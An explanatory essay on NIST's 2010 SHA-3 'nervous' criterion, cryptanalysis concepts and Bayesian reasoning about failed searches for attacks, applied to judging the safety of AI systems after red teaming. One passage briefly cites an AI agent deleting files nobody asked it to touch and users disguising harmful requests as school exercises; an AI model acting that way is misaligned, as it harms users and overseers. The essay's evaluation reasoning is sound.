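# When no attack is known: NIST's "nervous" criterion and the safety of deployed AI systems

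## The 2010 decision and the terms needed to follow it

The "nervous" criterion refers to a judgement that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made in December 2010. NIST sets the cryptographic standards that federal agencies must follow and that much of private industry adopts. It was running a public competition for a new hash function, an algorithm that condenses a message of any length into a short string of bits. On 9 December it cut the field from fourteen designs to five. Bill Burr, the manager of NIST's cryptographic technology group, wrote in the announcement that nobody had clearly broken any of the fourteen, but that NIST had passed over some algorithms with exceptional performance, "largely because something about them made us 'nervous,'" even though it knew of no clear attack on the full algorithm. Threatpost's *NIST Announces SHA-3 Hash Function Finalists*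 quoted the passage at length.

In general terms, the criterion is to reject a design with no known attack when specific unresolved doubts make a future attack too likely. NIST never made this an official rule. The word "nervous" comes from the announcement and describes NIST's evaluators. The announcement went out on the competition's mailing list, as Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues (2010), who designed one of the five surviving algorithms, reported two days later. Under the competition's rules (Federal Register, 2007), a panel of NIST employees made the selection after reading the public's analyses. The panel was to judge candidates on "their likelihood of resistance against future attacks", among other things, and could consider how much confidence NIST and other cryptographers had in a design's long-term security. Those clauses allowed the judgement that Burr described but set no threshold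 for it.

### Hash functions, collisions and preimages

A hash function is public and has no secret key, so anyone can run it. Its output, called the digest, has a fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is a password or a film. A slight change to the input changes the digest dramatically, so NIST's *And Then There Were Five* describes the digest as a sort of digital fingerprint.

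Electronic signatures are an everyday use of hash functions. When someone signs a contract electronically, the software first hashes the contract and then signs the digest. The recipient's software hashes the document again and checks that the result matches the signature. Signing the digest instead of the message makes the scheme more efficient and more secure, as NIST explains in the SHA-3 standard, provided that nobody can find a second document with the same digest. Such documents exist because there are far more possible messages than digests, so the scheme's security depends on how hard they are to find.

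A collision attack finds any two messages that share a digest. A forger could use one to prepare a fair contract and a fraudulent one with the same digest, have the victim sign the fair one, and attach the signature to the other. A preimage attack starts from a given digest and finds a message that produces it. Many websites store digests of passwords instead of the passwords themselves, and a preimage of a stored digest would work as a password. A second-preimage attack starts from someone else's message and finds a different one with the same digest.

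No design can prevent brute force, which means hashing one message after another until something matches. The cost of brute force is therefore the yardstick for everything else. Take a toy hash function with a 16-bit digest, which allows 65,536 different digests. Each message that an attacker tries has one chance in 65,536 of hitting a chosen digest, so a preimage takes about 65,536 attempts on average. A collision is much cheaper, because any two messages will do and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of messages. Only 256 messages already make 32,640 pairs, and about 300 messages give an even chance that some pair matches. (The same arithmetic explains why a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday.)

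For a digest of *n* bits, a brute-force preimage search takes about 2^*n* steps and a collision search about 2^(*n*/2). In the toy example, these are 65,536 and 256 steps. NIST's *Hash Functions* gives SHA-256 a preimage strength of 256 bits and a collision strength of 128 bits, or roughly 10^77 and 3 × 10^38 steps, both far too many to carry out.

An attack, in the cryptographer's sense, is a method that defeats a claimed security property with less work than the claim allows. It may still take a great deal of computation, and nobody need have carried it out. The attack that led to the competition was on SHA-1, a US government standard since 1995. SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 operations. In 2005 the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues described a method that would take an estimated 2^69, a figure NIST recorded in its report on a workshop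 that autumn. Wang's later improvements reduced the estimate to 2^63, about 131,000 times less work than brute force. NIST (2006) accepted that the attack was practical for an opponent with large resources, but noted that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet used it to produce a collision.

NIST wanted the new hash function to have collision resistance of about *n*/2 bits and preimage resistance of about *n* bits, and said it would regard any result to the contrary as a serious attack. At a conference in Leuven in February 2009, however, NIST's staff explained that such an attack might not disqualify a candidate if it took much more work than a brute-force collision search, if there was reason to think that nobody could extend it, and if the design had other merits. Regenscheid, Perlner and colleagues (2009), in *Status Report on the First Round of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm*, called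 such candidates "wounded, but not clearly broken". For instance, a preimage attack on a 512-bit digest that took 2^400 steps would need far fewer than the promised 2^512, but still far more than any computer could perform. Burr's remark that none of the fourteen was clearly broken therefore did not mean that all fourteen were free of known weaknesses.

### Rounds, partial attacks and distinguishers

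Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks on a design, and most of it deals with reduced versions of the design. Hash functions scramble their input by repeating a fairly simple mixing step, called a round. One round mixes the bits poorly, but twenty may mix them very well. Extra rounds generally make an attack harder and always make the function slower, so designers trade speed for security mainly by choosing the number of rounds. NIST invited designers to make this number adjustable, partly so that analysts could study versions with fewer rounds. It asked designers who didn't to supply a weakened version of their algorithm if at all possible.

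An attack on a weakened version, or on a single component, is a partial attack. *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012) gives an example for Keccak, the eventual winner. The best collision-type result reached five of Keccak's 24 rounds. It was a near collision, a pair of messages whose digests agree in almost every bit. Other partial attacks cover more rounds but target only a component. A hash function typically processes a long message block by block, using a fixed-size component called the compression function. An analyst who studies the compression function alone can choose inputs that an attacker on the whole hash function cannot set. For the other four finalists, the collision-type attacks that covered the most rounds were all on the compression function alone.

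Partial attacks do not harm anyone who uses the full algorithm, but they matter because they may lead to stronger attacks. Regenscheid and colleagues wrote that NIST considered types of attack that had preceded worse ones on older hash functions, even when the candidate still met its security targets. The security margin is the distance between the strongest version that analysts have attacked and the full design, and how far one can rely on it is a separate question.

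Distinguishers are the hardest results to interpret. A distinguisher is a test that shows a component behaving differently from an ideal random one, for example because a particular change in the input produces a particular change in the output more often than chance would allow. It does not necessarily help anyone find a collision or a preimage. Chang and colleagues list a distinguisher that covers all 24 rounds of the scrambling function inside Keccak and takes about 2^1579 steps. Brute force finds a preimage for the longest digest in 2^512 steps, far fewer than the distinguisher needs.

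Chang and colleagues give weight to distinguishers because each finalist came with a mathematical proof that the whole hash function is secure if its components behave ideally. A distinguisher shows that a component does not behave ideally, which removes the proof's premise, though the conclusion may still be true. Bernstein and Daemen had designed rival candidates, and in their mailing-list correspondence Bernstein objected that nobody had defined a distinguisher for a hash function in a way that was mathematically clear and did not trivially condemn every function. The difficulty is real, because any fixed, public function differs from a random one at least in that its digest for a given word is known in advance, and a "test" could simply look for that digest.

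NIST's evaluators, Sönmez Turan, Perlner and colleagues (2011), took a middle position in *Status Report on the Second Round of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm*. They considered a distinguisher that needed a lot of computation and applied to only one component of a hash function much less worrying than a practical collision on the whole function, even when both covered the same number of rounds.

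### The competition

Wang's attack on SHA-1 also cast doubt on SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, although SHA-2 had not been broken. NIST told federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 for digital signatures by the end of 2010 and to move to SHA-2. But the two have similar designs, and NIST acknowledged that similar techniques might one day work against SHA-2. It kept SHA-2 in service and, in November 2007, called for entries in a competition to find an alternative, SHA-3, that an attack on SHA-2 would be unlikely to affect. At the time, NIST saw no specific reason to think that a practical attack on SHA-2 was imminent, but it warned that a successful collision attack could have catastrophic effects for digital signatures.

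NIST had received 64 entries by the deadline of 31 October 2008. It accepted 51 of them that December. Regenscheid and colleagues explain that at this stage NIST checked only whether a submission was complete and met the formal requirements, not whether it was secure. Analysis by NIST and by cryptographers around the world then reduced the field to 14 in July 2009 and, after another year of public review, to five finalists in December 2010: BLAKE, Grøstl, JH, Keccak and Skein. NIST chose Keccak on 2 October 2012. NIST staff did their own cryptanalysis throughout, but Chang and colleagues credit the decision almost entirely to outside researchers' work.

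The rules ranked security first, cost second (speed and the memory or circuit area that an algorithm needs), and design characteristics third, chiefly flexibility and simplicity. Simplicity also affected security, since analysts can study a simple design more thoroughly. Despite the ranking, NIST had to consider security and speed together. Burr called it "meaningless" to discuss a hash function's security without relating it to performance. Adding rounds generally makes a hash function harder to break but slower, so almost anyone can make a slow one that is hard to break. When NIST rejected the very fast candidates, it gave up speed that it wanted.

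The judgement was so hard because it had to cover a long period. Sönmez Turan and colleagues point out that cryptographers would have studied the winner for only about three years by the time of the final choice, but NIST wanted it to remain secure for at least twenty. Standards do stay in use that long, and longer. In 2022 NIST gave remaining users until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1, a quarter of a century after Wang's attack. The evaluators in 2010 therefore had to consider what cryptanalysts might find by the 2030s, which they could judge only partly from the attacks known so far.

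Sönmez Turan and colleagues write that they used the figures on existing attacks to judge qualitatively how likely those attacks were to develop into something serious. They also asked whether NIST could become confident enough in each algorithm before the competition ended, so a candidate with no flaw could fail because the necessary analysis would not be finished in time. Some observers suggested slowing the process down. Shu-jen Chang, a computer specialist in Burr's group, told Route Fifty in *Secure hash competition down to the final 5* that NIST had not felt rushed and saw no need to slow down.

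### The question for AI systems

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two developers of advanced AI, jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". The companies defended such testing as best practice in cryptography, where people come to trust a system after repeated attempts to break it have failed. They also announced stronger measures to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

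Someone has to judge whether such measures work, and the evidence will be mostly tests. A failure here means harmful or forbidden behaviour by an AI system. It may happen without provocation, as when a program that carries out tasks on a computer deletes files nobody asked it to touch, or a user may provoke it, for instance by disguising a request for help with a break-in as a school exercise. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent failures, such as refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, or a filter that screens what users type. In red teaming, which corresponds roughly to cryptanalysis, testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

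Suppose a red team has spent some weeks looking for a particular kind of failure in a new AI system and has found none. The developer wants to release the system, and somebody must decide whether to call it safe. NIST's evaluators were in much the same position in December 2010. They were considering fast algorithms with no clear attack on any, and they refused some because of doubts. The question is whether a similar doubt would be a good enough reason to refuse the AI system.

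## What made NIST's cryptographers nervous

Burr's announcement in December 2010 did not name the algorithms that had made NIST nervous. Early in 2011, Sönmez Turan and colleagues explained the decision on each of the fourteen candidates. NIST had rejected nine, five of them (Blue Midnight Wish, Shabal, CubeHash, Fugue and Luffa) in large part because of possible attacks that nobody had found yet. After reading the explanation, an outside programmer who had done some work on BLAKE's software guessed in Kryptos Logic's *SHA-3 --- Round 3* (2011) that these same five had competed with Grøstl for the last place in the final.

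Burr's remark about algorithms with exceptional performance was probably mainly about Blue Midnight Wish and Shabal, since both were among the fastest candidates in software. Luffa and CubeHash stood out mainly in hardware, and Fugue's speed was average, but the evaluators reasoned about these three in much the same way.

### Blue Midnight Wish and Shabal

Blue Midnight Wish's compression function passes the data once through three different sub-functions. The middle one has sixteen steps, two of them more complicated than the other fourteen. The compression function has no single repeated round, so analysts can't reduce the number of rounds and designers can't raise it. Sönmez Turan and colleagues called the design irregular and not well understood, and they saw no obviously simple way to adjust its security margin or to trade speed for security.

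The algorithm had also needed a major repair. In the competition's first round, the cryptographer Søren Thomsen found practical near collisions in its compression function, and a way to find collisions slightly faster than brute force if the attacker can also choose internal starting values. The designers responded by changing the structure of the compression function and adding a final round of processing. The new structure would have stopped Thomsen's attack. NIST was generally comfortable when designers changed a constant or the number of rounds, but it distrusted structural changes because they made much of the earlier cryptanalysis obsolete. The repaired algorithm had in effect been studied for less time than its rivals.

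New partial attacks soon followed. Jian Guo and Thomsen published a practical distinguisher on the repaired compression function that works every time. In August 2010 Gaëtan Leurent, one of the designers of SIMD, showed how to make 96 bits of the chaining value collide in about 2^32 steps, where brute force would need about 2^48. The chaining value is the intermediate result that a hash function carries from one message block to the next. Before NIST decided in December, Leurent and Thomsen had extended the result to 300 of the 512 bits at a similar cost, where brute force would need about 2^150. The remaining 212 bits could still differ, so this was not a collision on the hash function. But the analysts had tripled the number of bits they controlled within four months, and because the design had no round count, nobody could easily measure how much security margin was left.

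The concern with Shabal was its keyed permutation, the scrambling step at its core. Several groups published distinguishers on it. The slowest took about 2^300 steps, too many to be practical, but others took 2^171 and 2^23, and one that lets the analyst choose related inputs needed a single query. That one works for any setting of Shabal's adjustable parameters, so the designers could not have prevented it by choosing slower settings. None of these distinguishers directly threatened the full hash function. The strongest preimage attack applied to a weakened 512-bit version, with two passes through the main loop instead of three, and still took 2^497 steps.

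The distinguishers also undermined Shabal's security proof, which had assumed an ideal keyed permutation. The designers rewrote the proof to rest on a weaker assumption that the known attacks did not contradict. NIST's evaluators accepted that the new proof accounted for those attacks, but it did not convince them that Shabal would withstand future ones. Their hesitation is reasonable, because an assumption chosen after seeing the attacks will necessarily be compatible with them, and this is weak evidence about the next attack.

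### CubeHash

CubeHash was Bernstein's design, and analysts had studied it a great deal. It keeps an internal state of 1,024 bits, divided into 32 words, and every round applies the same few operations to all the words in a regular pattern. Because of this regularity, if the words form equal pairs in any of fifteen particular arrangements, they will still do so after any number of rounds. About 2^516 of the 2^1024 possible states are symmetric in this sense, or roughly one in 2^508. An attacker who could steer the algorithm into such a state, and keep it there with suitably symmetric message blocks, would have far fewer states to search and might find collisions with less computation.

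At NIST's request, Bernstein (2009) explained in *CubeHash specification (2.B.1)* that the symmetries kept the code short. He argued that they did no harm because the algorithm starts from an asymmetric state and each message block touches too little of the state (32 of 128 bytes in the version NIST assessed) for an attacker to force it into symmetry. Bernstein promised to withdraw CubeHash from the competition if anyone produced a message that led to a symmetric state, and nobody had done so by the time NIST decided. After two years of public study, the best preimage attack that used the symmetries took slightly fewer than 2^384 steps on the 512-bit version, about as many as a generic attack that ignores how the rounds work.

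NIST still rejected CubeHash. Sönmez Turan and colleagues described the symmetries as "arguably a potential avenue for future attacks" and judged that another year of study would not be enough to determine whether they posed a threat. In 2009, Regenscheid and colleagues had already listed them among the most troubling things known about CubeHash and noted that relatively simple changes could remove them. Bernstein preferred to keep them because the loss of efficiency from removing them seemed greater than the benefit.

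NIST had other objections to CubeHash besides the symmetries. The 512-bit version that Bernstein recommended offered only about 2^388 steps of preimage resistance, well short of the 2^512 that NIST had asked for. He had also submitted a version that met the target, but it was about 32 times slower. NIST counted this against the design, along with poor speed on short messages and on processors that lack vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. CubeHash is an impure example of the nervous criterion because, even without the symmetries, NIST would have had a reason to reject it that any reader could check against the published requirements.

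### Fugue and Luffa

Few people had tried to break Fugue. In 2009 Regenscheid and colleagues knew of no outside analysis and hoped its promotion to the second round would attract some. A year later there was still very little analysis. One published collision attack needed 2^352 steps, far more than brute force. The result that worried NIST was a distinguisher by Jean-Philippe Aumasson and Raphael Phan on Fugue's finalization, the eighteen rounds that run after the algorithm has absorbed the whole message. The distinguisher covers all eighteen rounds and would still work if there were thirty.

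Fugue's designers had proved that differential cryptanalysis was unlikely to find collisions. This technique follows how a chosen difference between two inputs spreads through an algorithm, and it underlies many attacks on hash functions. NIST acknowledged the proof but was concerned more by how little was known about Fugue than by any flaw in it, and concluded that one more year of analysis could not establish enough confidence in the algorithm.

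Few people had analyzed Luffa, and their results were less reassuring. Its core repeats a step eight times. Analysts had found a collision attack on a version with four steps, and collisions on seven of the eight if they could choose the internal starting value. They had also found distinguishers on the full core. Nobody had published a proof that Luffa would be secure if its core were strong. Although Luffa was one of the best performers in hardware, NIST passed it over because so few analysts had already made considerable progress in attacking it.

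### The candidates that NIST judged differently

NIST's reasons for refusing the remaining four candidates varied. ECHO had a distinguisher on all the rounds of its internal permutation, and a collision attack had reached five of its eight rounds, yet Sönmez Turan and colleagues wrote that it appeared to be "a simple secure design". NIST refused it for poor performance almost everywhere. It refused Hamsi mainly because of an attack on the full algorithm, which finds second preimages for a 256-bit digest in about 2^251 steps instead of 2^256. Saving a factor of about 26 is useless in practice, but it leaves Hamsi short of the security that NIST had asked for. Hamsi also needed a lot of memory. SHAvite-3 had a weakness in the part that prepares the message for mixing, which left the 512-bit version with a fairly low security margin, and it was inefficient in hardware. SIMD needed very large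 circuits, and analysts had recently discovered symmetric states in it too.

NIST kept Grøstl despite results that resemble those against the designs it refused. Analysts had found collisions on six of its ten rounds, and a distinguisher covered the whole compression function of the 256-bit version. Luffa looks no worse by a simple count, with a collision attack on four of its eight steps, although analysts had come closer to the end of Luffa's compression function. Sönmez Turan and colleagues admitted that Grøstl's margin was "not ideal" and that the attacks on it had improved over time.

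The two differed in how much study lay behind their figures. Grøstl borrows its structure from AES, the encryption standard that NIST had chosen in 2000 and that cryptographers had examined intensively ever since. The evaluators reasoned that, after so much work on both AES and Grøstl, future results were less likely to narrow Grøstl's margin dramatically. Its modest margin therefore seemed safer to them than a similar one that few people had tried to reduce. How much such a margin can predict depends on how likely the searches for attacks were to succeed, which NIST did not try to calculate.

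### The criterion stated as conditions

NIST rejected a candidate out of nervousness when nobody had clearly broken the full algorithm but the evaluators could name a specific doubt that they did not expect the remaining study to settle in time.

The requirement of a nameable doubt excludes general unease but allows several kinds of doubt. For Shabal, the doubt was about a measured property of a component. For Blue Midnight Wish, it was partly about the structure, and for Fugue, it was largely about a lack of evidence. The evaluators also said that, in general, they viewed algorithms with very little cryptanalysis, or without a clearly adjustable security parameter, "with more suspicion". On that view, ignorance can be a reason for doubt if one can say what is unknown and why it matters.

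The deadline mattered as much as the doubt. With unlimited time, NIST could have kept every candidate in the competition until someone either broke it or explained the oddity away. But NIST planned to choose a winner in 2012, and Sönmez Turan and colleagues explicitly cited the shortage of time as a reason against CubeHash and Fugue. For the other three, the reader has to infer this reason from their general account of the selection.

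NIST's judgement seems to have been more than a hunch. Its doubts rested mostly on published results that other cryptographers could check, and it had raised most of them long before it acted on them. In September 2009, Regenscheid and colleagues wrote that the attacks on Blue Midnight Wish raised questions about its security, that Shabal's distinguishers remained a concern, that CubeHash's symmetries were troubling and that nobody outside the team seemed to have analysed Fugue. The designers and everyone else then had more than a year to respond. Luffa is the exception, because the 2009 assessment mentions no serious worry about it and the damaging results came later.

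The evaluators also treated similar facts alike, at least sometimes. They held symmetric states against both SIMD and CubeHash. They worried about the structural repair to Blue Midnight Wish, but not when Keccak's designers raised the number of rounds from 18 to 24 after a distinguisher appeared, because extra rounds leave the earlier analysis largely intact. Drawing such distinctions suggests that the evaluators were not acting on instinct alone.

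### The charge of arbitrariness

Still, nobody could have used these conditions to predict the five finalists. NIST set no level of doubt at which a candidate failed, and its statements about security margins are hard to turn into a threshold. A distinguisher had reached 57 of the 72 rounds in one version of Skein's compression function, yet Sönmez Turan and colleagues credited Skein with a high security margin. They gave little weight to distinguishers that need a lot of computation, and they held that rounds in different algorithms are not comparable. They also called it somewhat misleading to treat the margin as a single, well-defined quantity. This is a fair description of the evidence, but it leaves the weighing to the panel, so a designer who disagrees with the result has no calculation to check for errors.

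NIST counted the unconventional structure of Blue Midnight Wish against it but praised JH, one of the finalists, for an "innovative design". Yet in 2009 Regenscheid and colleagues had said that JH's compression function, too, was not well understood. The difference in treatment may be justified, since JH repeats a single round many times and the analyses published in 2010 raised no serious concern. But a critic could reply that "innovative" and "not well understood" describe the same property, and that the panel chose between the terms after deciding whether it liked the algorithm.

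There is a more technical objection to the weight NIST gave distinguishers. In *Extracts from the SHA-3 Competition*, Rijmen, who had co-designed AES, called some of the distinguishers published in those years "Texas sharpshooter fallacies", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Researchers can test any hash function for an unlimited number of properties, and some will look suspicious by chance. Rijmen did not single out Shabal, and the objection is weaker against Shabal than against most designs, because several groups found different irregularities in the same component and some took very little computation to detect. NIST also did not disqualify algorithms simply for having a distinguisher. Grøstl had one on its full compression function and still advanced.

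The complaint that the criterion punishes designers for other people's lack of interest is harder to answer. Fugue's designers could publish a proof, but they could not make anyone spend a year attacking their algorithm. Cryptanalysts choose their targets for their own reasons, including how easy a design is to understand and how many papers it might yield. Rijmen thought some candidates NIST dropped in the first cut, in 2009, were "victims of bad PR", and attention was scarce in the second round as well. This was unfair to Fugue if the competition was meant to reward the best design, but NIST's purpose was to find a standard that governments and companies could rely on for decades. An unexamined algorithm is a poor choice for such a standard, even if it is excellent.

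Extensive study did not guarantee success either. CubeHash had received plenty, and NIST's evaluators called it a simple and well-understood design, but they rejected it because the analysis had left one question open. To a designer, this standard can seem impossible to meet, since a design can be rejected for too little study or for a great deal of study that ends without a verdict. Such a rejection is also hard to appeal. Bernstein had issued a challenge that offered a clear way to prove him wrong, and nobody had managed it, but this did not prove him right because no designer can rule out an attack that has yet to be devised.

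Bernstein's own published complaints concerned quantum attacks, not the symmetries. In *Quantum attacks against Blue Midnight Wish, ECHO, Fugue, Grøstl, Hamsi, JH, Keccak*, and four other candidates, published four weeks before the decision, Bernstein (2010) argued that a quantum computer would violate the security claims of eleven of the fourteen designs, whereas no attack violated any of CubeHash's. This is a fair criticism of his rivals' wording, but it is little help in judging which design was strongest. The attack is a general quantum search that would find preimages for a 224-bit digest in about 2^112 steps instead of 2^224, and it works on CubeHash too. It does not violate CubeHash's claims because Bernstein's submission had warned of it in advance.

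His other complaint is stronger. In *Cryptographic competitions*, Bernstein (2024) called the 2^512 preimage target "useless" and blamed it for making SHA-3 larger and slower than necessary. His earlier submission explained that anyone able to perform 2^256 operations could already find collisions in every candidate with a 512-bit digest, so protection against preimage attacks requiring more operations would not help. The Kryptos Logic blogger mostly agreed, regretted CubeHash's exit and inferred from NIST's long discussion that the refusal had not been "a no-brainer". But Bernstein was arguing against a published rule, which is easier to criticize than nervousness because it is definite, and he could show exactly where he thought it was wrong.

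NIST may also have been biased. It had chosen AES itself and might be expected to trust similar designs. The same blogger thought that NIST had been "shoehorning" an AES-based candidate into the final, since Grøstl was fairly slow and possibly vulnerable to attacks that measure how long a computation takes. But favouring AES in general would not explain the result very well, because NIST rejected ECHO and SHAvite-3, which both reuse the AES round directly. Rijmen noticed that the five finalists covered all corners of the design space and thought this was probably no coincidence. Sönmez Turan and colleagues confirmed that they wanted dissimilar finalists, so that a single new technique would be unlikely to break them all, but they called this a secondary consideration and said that the available candidates made it easy to satisfy.

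NIST had not always preferred caution to speed. When it chose AES, it judged that the finalist Serpent had a high security margin and Rijndael an adequate one, and it selected Rijndael. As Bernstein points out, NIST's only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. That choice does not contradict the one in 2010, since a smaller margin is not the same as an unresolved doubt, but it shows that the nervousness was specific to one panel at one time. That panel had good reason to worry, because several older hash functions had collapsed in 2004 and 2005.

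NIST's procedure made up for some of the vagueness. In September 2010 John Kelsey, one of its cryptographers, sent the competition's mailing list the slides of a talk on how he was thinking about the finalists, and asked for comments before anything was final. Bellovin (2010), in *Slides on the SHA-3 competition*, passed the message on to a wider audience. NIST explained its decision later than some people wanted. When Schneier (2011), in *NIST SHA-3 News*, reported that NIST had published its reasons, one reader recalled many complaints on the mailing list that the announcement had come without them. The reader, who found none of the choices very surprising, said NIST had promised from the start to give its reasons.

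NIST's published reasons are specific enough to rebut the accusation that it rejected algorithms on a feeling. But another competent panel reading the same papers might have kept CubeHash and dropped Grøstl, and could have defended that choice just as carefully, because the criterion limits which reasons count but doesn't set how much weight each one gets.

### MD6, a design whose own team had doubts

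A year and a half earlier, a team of designers had applied a similar standard to its own entry, MD6. The team was led by Ron Rivest, who had also designed MD5, an older hash function that was broken by then. At the beginning of July 2009, about three weeks before NIST announced the fourteen second-round candidates, Rivest wrote to the mailing list that MD6 was "not yet ready for the next SHA-3 round". Schneier explained in *MD6 Withdrawn from SHA-3 Competition* that MD6 would have had to run with only 30 to 40 rounds to be fast enough to compete, and at that number the designers lost their proof that it resisted differential attacks.

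Nobody had broken MD6, and Rivest still described it as apparently robust and secure. Bellovin, in *MD6 withdrawn from SHA-3 competition*, reported that the team could not match the speed of SHA-2, as NIST required, while keeping the proof, which the team regarded as very important. The case meets all the conditions that NIST's later refusals met: there was no known attack, the doubt was specific, and the team did not expect to resolve it before the next round.

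Rivest's team applied a stricter standard than NIST's evaluators, who mostly worried about observed irregularities. The team was unwilling to proceed without a security proof and suggested that NIST demand one from every candidate. Finney (2009), in *MD6 withdrawn from SHA-3 competition*, asked how many other candidates could offer one for a version faster than SHA-2. If very few could, the requirement would have eliminated most candidates without showing that their algorithms were weak.

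NIST's evaluators valued proofs and said so, but they treated a proof as one piece of evidence among several. They rejected Fugue, although its designers had proved a result against differential attacks. They advanced JH, which Rijmen notes generalises the mixing method of AES without the proof that accompanies it there. The evaluators gave more weight to whether many capable people had tried to break an algorithm and how far they had got.

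## How much a failed search for attacks shows

A short calculation shows how much confidence a failed attempt to break an algorithm should add. NIST's evaluators never did this calculation, but it helps explain why they could reasonably prefer Grøstl, which many analysts had attacked with some success, to Fugue, which hardly anyone had attacked.

### The odds formula

A null result is a search that ends without an attack. Its value depends on the detection probability, *d*, which is the chance that the search would have found a flaw if there was one. Assume for now that a search never reports an attack on a sound design. A sound design then always produces a null result, while a flawed design produces one with probability 1 − *d*. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which here is simply 1 − *d*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when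 new evidence comes in, then gives:

odds of a flaw after the null result = odds of a flaw before it × (1 − *d*)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of one in three means odds of 1 to 2, or 0.5. Suppose a cryptographer gives a new design a one-in-three chance of containing a flaw, and a search that would detect a flaw with probability 0.6 finds nothing. The odds fall to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is a probability of 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If the probability of detection is 0.9, the odds fall to 0.05 and the probability of a flaw to about 5%.

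For example, suppose 100 of 300 designs are flawed. A search with *d* = 0.6 exposes 60 of the flawed designs and misses 40, so 40 of the 240 designs that pass are flawed, or one in six. A search with *d* = 0.9 misses only 10, so 10 of the 210 that pass are flawed, or one in 21.

The conclusion depends on the starting estimate as well as the search. Someone who begins 90% sure that a design is flawed should still put the chance at about 47% after a null result with *d* = 0.9. Reaching a very low probability requires a nearly perfect search. Lowering the chance of a flaw from one in three to one in a thousand requires a *d* of about 99.8%, which seems very hard to justify for a new hash function.

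False alarms weaken a null result slightly. If a search wrongly reports an attack on a sound design with probability *f*, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). With *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, the cryptographer's final probability that an attack exists is 18% instead of 17%. In cryptanalysis *f* is usually small, because anyone can run a practical attack and see whether it works. When an attack needs too much computation to run, experts have to check it, which is slow.

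Whenever *d* is above zero, a failed search is some evidence that there is no flaw, so the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong if taken literally. The probability of a flaw before a search has to equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If finding an attack would raise that probability, finding none therefore has to lower it. In the example with *d* = 0.6, the search finds an attack one time in five, which makes a flaw certain, and finds nothing four times in five, which leaves a one in six chance of a flaw. The weighted average is one in three, the cryptographer's starting probability.

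The philosopher Elliott Sober analyzed the saying this way in 2009, using fossils as an example. If finding an intermediate fossil would support the view that two species share an ancestor, then failing to find one counts against that view, but only slightly, because few organisms leave fossils that anybody finds. The saying is good advice about weak searches. With *d* = 0.05, for example, a null result lowers the cryptographer's estimate only from 33% to 32%.

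A flaw that nobody ever finds does not harm a standard's users, so NIST had to worry only about attacks that somebody would find during the algorithm's service life. Analysts in 2010 could search only with the methods of the time, but an attacker in 2030 would have twenty more years of ideas. The value of *d* was therefore lower for attacks that people might find by 2030 than for attacks within reach of existing methods, and nobody knew by how much.

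### What determines the detection probability

Effort is the most obvious influence on *d*. If each week of work has a 10% chance of exposing a particular flaw, the detection probability is about 65% after ten weeks and about 88% after twenty. This assumes that earlier failures don't change the chance of success in later weeks. In practice, analysts tend to try their most promising ideas first, so later weeks probably add less until somebody invents a technique that gives them promising new ideas to try.

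Effort is also very unevenly distributed. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench* that some algorithms have no known break but have had little attention, usually because they left a competition early. They think it plausible that practical attacks on these algorithms exist and that nobody has looked for them. The lack of a known attack is therefore much weaker evidence of security for these algorithms than for AES, NIST's encryption standard, which has had far more attention.

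Skill matters too, and Fluri and colleagues measured it for AI systems that do cryptanalysis. They gave five AI models 49 cryptographic designs with known practical attacks, and counted an attack only if a program carried it out successfully. The weakest model, GLM-5.2, broke 32 designs and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42, which gives rough estimates for *d* of 0.65 and 0.86. In the earlier example, a null result from GLM-5.2 would lower the probability of a flaw from one in three to about 15%, and one from Claude Mythos 5 would lower it to about 7%. When a model failed, it had typically identified the right kind of weakness but run out of budget before producing working code, so *d* would probably have been higher with more effort.

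Those estimates are likely to be too generous for a new design. People had already found all 49 flaws, and a flaw that has escaped everyone is probably harder to find than average. Some of the models may also have remembered a published attack, although Fluri and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that in many cases the models had taken a different route from the published one. Still, testing a search on designs with known flaws is one of the few ways to measure *d* rather than guess it.

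The variety of methods also matters, but is easier to overlook. Ten null results are ten times as much evidence as one only if the searches are independent. Suppose a method can detect 60% of the kinds of flaw that a design might have, and finds a flaw of those kinds five times in six. One search then has a *d* of 0.5, and a null result lowers the probability of a flaw from one in three to 20%. Ten null results would lower it to about one in 2,000 if the searches were independent. But repeated searches with this method all miss the same 40% of flaws, so the probability cannot fall below about 17%, however many there are. Adding a single search with a different method that is equally reliable, and can detect half of the kinds that the first one misses, would lower it to about 10%.

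Brown (2021), in *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks*, argues that encrypting data with two different schemes lowers the risk of a future attack mostly because attacks on the two are independent. If one new idea would break both, the second scheme adds little protection.

Even a mathematical proof cannot detect some kinds of flaw. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) discusses seL4, a small operating-system core. Researchers proved that its 8,700 lines of code kept data confidential, using about 200,000 lines of proof. A few years later, other researchers published Spectre, an attack that reveals secrets through tiny differences in processor timing. The proof did not cover timing, so its probability of detecting this flaw was zero, and another 200,000 lines of the same kind would not have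 raised it. Böhme argues that every security tool misses some flaws.

Böhme concludes from this that we should assume any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws. In the formula, the starting odds are then so high that no realistic null result makes much difference. We need not be so pessimistic about a hash function, because it is much smaller than a browser or an operating system and analysts can specify exactly what an attack on it has to achieve. But the example of seL4 shows why the variety of searches can matter more than the amount of work put into any one.

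### The 2026 search for a better attack on AES

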